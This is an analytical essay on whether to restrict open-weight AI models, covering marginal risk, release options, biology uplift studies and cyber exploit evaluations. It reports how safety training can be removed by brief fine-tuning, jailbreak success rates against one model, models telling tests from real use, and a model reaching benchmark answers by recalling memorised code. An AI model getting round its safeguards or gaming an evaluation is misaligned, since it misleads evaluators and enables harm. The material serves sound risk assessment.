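# Deciding when to restrict open-weight AI models under uncertainty about present and future misuse

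## Open weights, marginal risk and the decision to be made

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's service, such as a chatbot or a programming interface. Each time a developer finishes a capable model, someone has to decide whether to publish its parameters. The decision is hard because publication is permanent, while evidence about misuse arrives slowly, much of it after publication.

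### What publication gives away

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the expensive part. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the figure for today's leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending and needs only enough hardware to run the model. People often call models with downloadable weights "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers withhold the training data and code, but the weights are enough for someone who wants to use or alter the model.

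A hospital with a copy of the model can run it on its own machines and never send patient records to a third party. A developer can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples) to work in a minority language or draft legal documents. Researchers can study its internal workings, which a programming interface does not expose. But a user can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and only one person has to do this well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can strip the safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users to download. They add that the largest models still need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from frontier models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

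The developer of a closed model can monitor for patterns of abuse, filter requests and answers, ban accounts, send a fix to every user at once, or switch the model off. Once the weights are published, the developer can do none of this for downloaded copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete the files, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. The safety training stays in the weights, but it is fragile. According to the UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes were enough to undo the effects of the safety fine-tuning methods then in use.

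In June 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the order and said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The company could do this because it controlled access to them. If the weights had been public, neither the company nor the government could have cut off access to copies already downloaded.

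### From hosted access to public weights

A developer has several options between keeping a model in-house and giving it to everyone. The table follows the range that Bengio and colleagues describe and includes the gated download that Tse and colleagues also consider.

| Release option | What users get | What the developer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing | Every control |
| Hosted access | An app or website | Monitoring, filters, bans, repairs, withdrawal |
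| Programming interface | Access from their own software | The same controls |
| Interface with fine-tuning | A customised version on the developer's servers | The same controls, though customers may train safeguards away |
| Gated download | The weights, for approved users | A say in who gets the first copies |
| Public weights | The weights, for anyone, sometimes with code and data | Licence terms that are hard to enforce |

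Developers lose the most control over a model when someone first downloads its weights, even if the download is gated. Meta restricted access to the weights of LLaMA 1 in 2023, and they leaked online anyway. A gated download is therefore closer to publication than its name suggests, at least when many people are given access.

A developer can also move down the table in stages, as the Chinese company Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened access more widely through its programming interface, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, so it is the developer's own description of its conduct. It does show that a company can delay publishing the weights and still publish them. A developer cannot move back up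 the table, however, because it cannot close a model once the weights are public.

The decision whether to release a model's weights is mostly up to its developer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for this decision, so one company could freely publish a kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release. More than a year later, Tse and colleagues still saw no consensus on how to manage the risks.

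Governments are now closer to deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies signed a letter defending open weights. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among them, and OpenAI and Google soon joined (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells closed models and several signatories publish open ones. But they disagree less than the quarrel suggested. Much of their disagreement is about which models have dangerous capabilities, which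 is partly a matter of measurement.

China, where many of the leading open models come from, has not settled the question either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi Jinping called in the same speech for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. No single government controls the outcome, because weights published in one country are available in the rest. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

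### Marginal risk

An open-weight model that recites facts about a pathogen may add nothing to what Wikipedia already offers. To blame the model for the whole danger of the pathogen would be a mistake, and the concept of marginal risk exists to prevent it. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. As a difference:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

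Much of the disagreement is about the second term. It is never zero, since search engines, older open models and imperfectly guarded closed ones remain available. It also depends on what the developer does instead of publishing. If the alternative is a hosted service, the second term includes that service's failures, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. Anthropic's objection to the June order also concerned the second term. It reported that other publicly available models could find the same software flaws without any trick to get round their safeguards. But as the US telecommunications agency NTIA cautioned in 2024, the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

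Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security, into six steps for estimating marginal risk. One of their worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to search other software for exploitable flaws.

1. Identify the threat: the misuse, the way someone would carry it out, and the people who might try. Here they range from lone hackers to states, whose resources differ enormously.
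2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also need only one flaw, where a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first and patch what they find. They arrange protections in layers, and many companies pay outsiders to report flaws.
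4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search successfully with an open model. Nor was it clear that a closed model would stop them, because a request to find a flaw can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the person responsible for fixing it.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is new. Language models had already extended the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
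6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

The paper concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low, but that conclusion depends heavily on the sixth step. A reader who doubts that the balance will hold as models improve can accept the first five steps and still reject the result for a later model. This is a strength of the method, since it shows which step is in dispute.

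The method can also show that open models add risk. Several of the authors work at organisations that publish or host such models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but when the group applied the same six steps to sexualised images of real people made without their consent, it found considerable marginal risk. Open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce, and victims had already suffered demonstrable harm.

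Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and judged the analysis incomplete in six of them. They cautioned that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But on its own, such a study does not establish whether open models increase the risk.

Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model. The authors acknowledge that their framework does not provide a way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit or account for what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It covers only known kinds of misuse. It also assesses one release at a time, although Bengio and colleagues observe that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases.

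### Two ways to be wrong

A developer who has gone through the six steps for a model that is ready for release will end up with a range, perhaps a wide one. Testers may have missed an ability, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes a miss more likely. Nobody knows who will download the weights or what they will build. The next model will probably be more dangerous, but how much more is uncertain.

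The decision-maker can restrict a model too early, needlessly denying researchers, small companies and defenders a model that was harmless enough. A rule written before anyone understood the danger may also target the wrong thing and be hard to repeal. The decision-maker can also restrict too late, after a model with dangerous capabilities is already public. Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which early action risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

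With open weights, the two errors are unequal in one respect, because publication cannot be reversed. A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, though it cannot recover the lost time. A restriction imposed after publication protects only against later models. Özcan and colleagues reach the cautious conclusion that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake.

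The inference is sound, but irreversibility alone cannot settle whether to restrict a model, because it counts against every release, including those of models too weak to hurt anyone. How much it matters depends on how likely serious harm is, how bad it would be, and whether the same misusers would get a substitute anyway, meaning another model or tool with much the same capability.

The phrase "gains from future models" is ambiguous. It can mean growth in dangerous capability, such as skill at designing pathogens or breaking into networks, or it can mean growth in benefits. The two often rise together, since the knowledge that helps a medical researcher can also help a poisoner, but they need not rise at the same rate. If releasing a model would bring benefits of 10 and expected harm of 2, in made-up units, a successor described as "twice as capable" could bring 20 and 4, which would strengthen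 the case for release, or 20 and 40, in which case the expected harm would exceed the benefits.

Growth in danger and growth in benefits also affect different decisions. A steep rise in danger is a reason to have a restriction ready before the successor arrives. It is a reason not to publish today's model only if doing so would bring the successor sooner or make it harder to restrict. A steep rise in benefits means that more is lost if a restriction stays in place after the reason for it has gone.

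The decision-maker starts by assessing what present models add to biological and cyber misuse, where the evidence is richest. They weigh the expected harm against the benefits, then estimate when more dangerous capabilities will be openly available. They need both estimates before choosing between restricting now and waiting. That choice also requires a restriction suited to the danger and a threshold, set in advance, at which stronger restrictions apply. After the model is released or withheld, the decision-maker checks the decision against what happened.

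## Measuring what current open models add to biological misuse

No one can test directly whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because the test would require people to try to make them, which is a crime. Developers and governments use indirect tests instead. They give models exam questions, compare how well novices work with and without a model, or retrain a model to be as dangerous as they can make it. These tests bear on the fourth step of Kapoor and colleagues' method, the search for evidence of marginal risk. The results seem to conflict at first. Open-weight models outscore virologists on written questions, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices.

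### What each measurement can show

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Testers can run it on a dozen models and again on each new one, so it is the easiest way to compare an open-weight model with its rivals. The score measures how well a model answers questions phrased by experts, but not whether someone without training would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or manage to carry out a right one.

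A human trial measures uplift, the improvement in a person's performance at a harmful task that comes from using the model. One group works with the model and another works without it, usually with ordinary internet access, and uplift is the difference in their performance. This measure comes closest to marginal risk, which is the difference in risk with and without the model. But trials are slow, researchers have to substitute harmless tasks or written plans for harmful ones, and the estimate is imprecise when few participants in either group succeed.

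In malicious fine-tuning, testers train a model further to estimate how harmful a misuser could make it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train away the refusals. The testers still have to score the altered model on a benchmark or in a trial, so their estimate is subject to the limits of whichever they choose.

These methods are better at detecting danger than at establishing safety. Machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

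### Benchmark scores

The non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, with explicitly hazardous material left out. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false one, so even on the shortest questions a blind guess would succeed about once in 15 tries. According to the summary in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the leading model in 2025, a closed one, outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

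Open-weight models have since outscored the experts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models, including the company's Beam, on four SecureBio tests.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only part | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | Beam, 61% |
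| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with the pathogens that most concern biosecurity experts, and even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on it. Reflection benefits if Beam looks ordinary among its rivals, but that would not explain why every rival beat the experts. The scores may be low because a refusal earned no credit on any of the four tests, so a copy with its refusals removed might do better. On the other hand, Reflection left out the 172 virology questions that come with images, and laboratory work depends a good deal on visual observation.

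A model can reach this level without being the best of its kind. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an open-weight model built for programming roughly matched the experts on the virology and human-pathogen tests, even though it scored at or below other open models.

Models have not outperformed experts on every test. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 108 questions about fixing failed experiments. To write them, OpenAI planted errors in common laboratory protocols, described the failed result and asked how to fix the procedure. The median score among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%, and every model in the comparison scored lower, including OpenAI's closed model o3.

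### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with ordinary internet access. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

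The participants had five tasks: pipetting accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three are proxies for the core of reverse genetics, the method of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could attempt it as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

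| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

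The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had specified in advance. Five people without models completed the core tasks, compared with four people with them. The confidence interval is so wide that models could have cut a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

None of the differences between the full groups was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came close, and it was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, with 80% succeeding with models against 63% without. This was one of several comparisons, with no correction for their number, so it is suggestive at most. But participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across the last four tasks. When Hong and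 colleagues pooled all the tasks in a post hoc statistical analysis, they estimated that access to models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Far fewer people succeeded, which greatly reduced the trial's statistical power. They later calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. From a baseline of 6.6%, these would be success rates of about 12% and 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not raise novices' success rate to 40%, but weak evidence against a rise from 6.6% to 12%, which would nearly double the number of novices who succeed.

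### Trials on screen and on paper

In the same month, Zhang and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result. On eight sets of biology tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

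However, no one in this study did laboratory work. Six of the eight task sets were question benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so a novice could do well by passing on a model's answer. The study also had fewer participants than its output suggests. Ten people without a scientific background did the question benchmarks, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with programming experience did the longer computer tasks, usually one each. Even so, an effect this large is hard to attribute to chance, and novices can get a great deal of expert knowledge out of a model. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares this study with the laboratory trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

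Planning an attack falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study led from Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, 139 of them in biology. One group had an unreleased frontier model from the start, another had only the internet, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

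Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, although they rated 19% of the assisted plans as reaching expert-level instruction. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scale and appeared in both the new plans and the revised ones, so they would have recorded a smaller gain as none. They did find material uplift for radiological weapons with the same procedure, which makes it less likely that the test was too insensitive to detect it in biology. One limitation they acknowledge is that nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would work.

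The newest trial is Reflection AI's own, which tested two open-weight models, Beam and its rival Kimi K3. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten with each model, had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus in a laboratory. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, which was about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

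The design cannot support that conclusion. No group worked without a model, so the trial has no baseline for measuring uplift, and ten people per group are too few to estimate how often a rare success occurs. Rare successes matter more than the median result for misuse, because one is enough. The trial can test whether Beam adds to the help already available from Kimi K3, and it offers slight evidence that Beam does not. That is the right comparison for the marginal risk of a single release, but comparing each model only with the one before it would not show how much the help had increased in total.

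### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

None of the trials covers a misuser who alters the model. OpenAI tested that case before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from the larger version of the model, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology. They did this to simulate a skilled, well-funded attacker who could not build such a model from scratch.

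They compared the altered model with a version of o3 without refusals and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. All the comparisons used four tests chosen by OpenAI, and those with o3 and DeepSeek also used four tests run with SecureBio.

| Altered gpt-oss compared with | OpenAI's four tests | SecureBio's four tests, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (closed) | One point higher on unwritten laboratory know-how, lower on the other three | About the same |
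| Open-weight models | Level with Kimi K2 on know-how, slightly above DeepSeek on repairing protocols, within noise of all three on long-form questions, clearly ahead on troubleshooting | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with web browsing |

On the long-form test, gpt-oss scored zero with its safety training intact because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above the human experts. A developer who tested only the version meant for release would have missed this capability. The altered model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols.

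The altered gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" capability level in its internal policy. At that level, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They wrote that these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights, but stressed that the final judgement was also based on threat models and safeguards.

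The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as the earlier judgement about o3, and the margin was probably thin, since OpenAI was by then treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison with open models. They did not fine-tune the rival models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss would add. That error was on the cautious side for this release, but it also means that the open models of 2025, once fine-tuned for misuse, were more capable than any published scores showed.

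### How readily open models answer

Some of the newest tests measure whether models will answer sensitive questions, rather than how capable they are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.AI released it in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than US models. Publicly available jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

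CAISI scored compliance and detail but did not check whether the biology was right, so the finding does not measure uplift. The comparison is also uneven, because the US models ran with their companies' filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a user's own machine. These conditions fairly reflect what users of each model encounter in practice. CAISI treats the result as a lower bound because anyone who hosts GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals entirely.

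Reflection AI put 398 high-risk biology requests to the same 13 open-weight models. Muse Glimmer, Beam and gpt-oss refused between 61% and 77% of the requests, while the other ten models refused no more than 36%. Refusal rates matter for a casual misuser who uses a model as released, but very little for someone willing to look for an altered copy. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models were already public in 2025.

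### Why high scores and small uplift can both be true

A benchmark compares a model with an expert, while a trial compares novices who have the model with novices who do not. A model can answer virology questions better than a virologist and still do little for a beginner, if the beginner cannot get useful answers from it or lacks something other than knowledge.

There is evidence that novices do not get all the help models can offer, and that they also lack practical skills that models may not teach well. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and a novice may not know to ask them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of what they were looking at, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices working with models, so the novices were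 not getting all the help the models could offer. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because keeping a culture sterile and recognising healthy cells are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

A trial can also miss a model's help with one step of a job, because success depends on completing every step. Suppose a job has three independent steps and a novice has a 40% chance at each. The chance of finishing is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. A model that raises the chance at one step to 60% raises the total to 9.6%. That is a 50% relative increase, but a trial with 77 people in each group would usually fail to detect it. A real attacker would face more steps that the trial left out, including getting materials and setting up a laboratory.

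So the two sets of results are broadly consistent. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices a lot of help with knowledge and a modest amount with laboratory work, too little for a trial of that size to confirm. But all the trials recruited novices or people with a little college science. Someone with laboratory skills who lacks some of the relevant knowledge, such as a biologist from another speciality, might gain more because they could ask the right questions and spot wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also notes that uplift may depend on the user's expertise. For misusers with that kind of training, benchmark scores may be a better guide than the novice trials.

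### How the laboratory result ages

Participants in the laboratory trial used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. These were all closed models, but the altered gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, so the trial is a reasonable guide to the best open-weight model of that summer. It is a poorer guide to the open-weight models of 2026. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025 that is newer than any in the trial. That rating covers mathematics, software and general science and is not specific to biology, but there is no obvious reason to expect models' ability in biology to have stayed the same.

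Some parts of the result will become outdated sooner than others. DNA assembly was the one task on which the group with models did slightly worse, judging from the transcripts because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Newer models should make fewer of these errors in design and planning. In Reflection AI's tests, 11 of the 13 open-weight models solved each of ten DNA-design problems at least once in three attempts, according to an automatic check. The trial used different problems, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but the obstacle looks smaller than it was. People are also getting more practice with models than the four hours of training that the participants received. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

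The trial's pooled range, from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold gain on a typical task, is a starting point for a decision about a current open-weight model, but its upper end is probably too low. How much too low will remain unknown until someone repeats the experiment with newer models. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

In the group without models, 71 of 76 people did not complete the core tasks, despite having eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and internet access. This finding should stay relevant longer than the others because it doesn't depend on what any model could do. To make novices dangerous, a model would have to get them past whatever stopped those 71, which was partly a lack of manual skill.

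## Measuring what current open models add to cyber misuse

Cyber misuse is easier to test than biological misuse. Testers can legally set a model to attack software on their own machines, see whether the attack works, and repeat it as often as their budget allows. The model carries out most of the attack itself, so the result depends much less on the manual skill that held novices back in the laboratory. The main weakness of these tests is that the target usually has fewer defences than a real one.

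GLM-5.3 is the most useful open-weight model to study, because at least five organisations other than its developer have tested it. Z.ai published the weights under the permissive MIT licence in August 2026, after a two-week delay for safety checks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

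### From a flaw to harm

A software flaw harms nobody until someone exploits it, which takes several more steps. An attacker may skip some of these steps or do them in a different order.

| Step | What the attacker does | How far the tests cover it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a flaw | Discovers a mistake in the software, or learns of one from a published fix | Partly, since many tests use old, known flaws |
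| Building an exploit | Writes code that uses the flaw to take some control of the program | Well |
| Escaping the program | Gets past surrounding protections, such as the sandbox that confines a browser | In one study, on two browsers |
| Reaching victims | Chooses targets and delivers the attack | Not at all |
| Moving through a network | Goes from the first machine to those that hold something valuable | In simulated networks |
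| Avoiding detection | Hides from security staff and software | Hardly at all |
| Causing harm | Steals, extorts or disrupts | Only as far as taking data |

According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a shortage of skilled people has historically limited exploit building more than any other step. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and he expects AI agents that help with many tasks at once to bring the larger change. That economy includes brokers who sell access to networks, so attackers may be able to pay someone else for a step they cannot do themselves. A step that the tests leave out is therefore not necessarily an obstacle.

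### Finding flaws

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that 1,097 of the vulnerabilities were of medium or high severity and some were about 40 years old. Z.ai also reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. The company has an obvious financial interest in these figures. Its shares rose more than 2,000% between January and late June as its models drew closer to American ones, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

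*GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post by noze, points out that a high CyberGym score is not evidence that a model can discover new flaws. When the benchmark's creators looked for new flaws, they got 759 crashes, and checking these by hand left nine confirmed new flaws, about one for every 84 crashes. Z.ai graded its 2,436 findings by severity, so it had probably done some checking already, but a raw count like this can shrink a great deal when the findings are checked.

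The AI security company Irregular found another reason for caution when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, as Pogorelec reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that can reproduce the original code can find a planted change by comparing the two versions. Comparison would help much less with a flaw that was always in the code, because the reproduced version would contain it too.

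### Exploits for a browser engine

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, covers the next step. It has 41 tasks, each built on a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model submits code, a grading tool runs it, and the score rises from 0 to 16 as the code gains more control over the engine. A full score requires arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can make the engine run any code they like.

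Several testers have used it. CAISI included it in its September 2026 assessment of GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran it in October, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI had jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The table gives all scores as percentages of the maximum.

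| Model | Tester | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, best of three attempts | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute, one attempt | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Japan's institute | 33% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's institute | 21% |

The testers used different conditions, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the gap between GLM-5.3 and the earlier open-weight models is large, and two government institutes found it independently of Z.ai. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks and GLM-5.2 on none. Kimi K3 also achieved it on none, while the strongest models in the British and American comparison averaged 20. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost the Japanese institute an estimated $679.

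These institutes sell no models, although CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as competition. A more important limitation is that ExploitBench runs V8 without the rest of the browser. A real browser has other protections, including a sandbox, so taking over the engine does not by itself give an attacker the rest of the computer. The flaws are also public, so their solutions may have been in a model's training data.

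The Japanese institute nearly reported the opposite result. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The logs showed that the model never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it wrote in those tasks earned no points. The institute changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. Because the model was the same in both runs, the increase came from better elicitation, the work testers do to bring out the most a model can do.

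Earlier in October, the same institute concluded from its test of GLM-5.2 that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 was already available to download by then. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute now warns that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks it, because attackers can choose their own tools and methods.

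Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it had at first restricted to selected defenders because the model was skilled at building exploits. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These figures cover only producing a working attack on a piece of software, not reaching a victim or avoiding detection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never got past those of Anthropic's safeguarded models.

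Anthropic gains if customers and governments think an open rival is dangerous. But the finding is awkward for the company, because it means a free model came close to one Anthropic had held back. CAISI's and the Japanese institute's results make the general finding credible, though they did not test the same thing. As with refusals in biology, the safeguard figures matter less than the capability figures for deciding whether to restrict a model.

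### Whole browsers

A successful attack on V8 alone does not show whether GLM-5.3 can defeat a complete, up-to-date product. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on Firefox and Chrome in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They work with Epoch AI, a research group that does not sell models.

Their study concerns the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so anyone can read a fix before it reaches users, and a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours. It built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and no provider's safeguards interrupted the work. Someone only had to open the attacker's web page for the attack to be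 able to read a file from their computer and send it away.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results, because all six versions came out after GLM-5.3. The browser also had its normal protections. But the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on an additional, unpublished flaw as well as the one in the patch gap, so the six successes were not fully independent. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect similar attacks to be harder now.

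Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing after setup. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including early experiments and building a realistic offline environment, which averages about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A newcomer would have to pay some of the initial cost, but someone with a working setup could attack the next version for roughly $1,000. The researchers ran the attacks offline, so they didn't have to lure a real victim to the page or hide from a security team.

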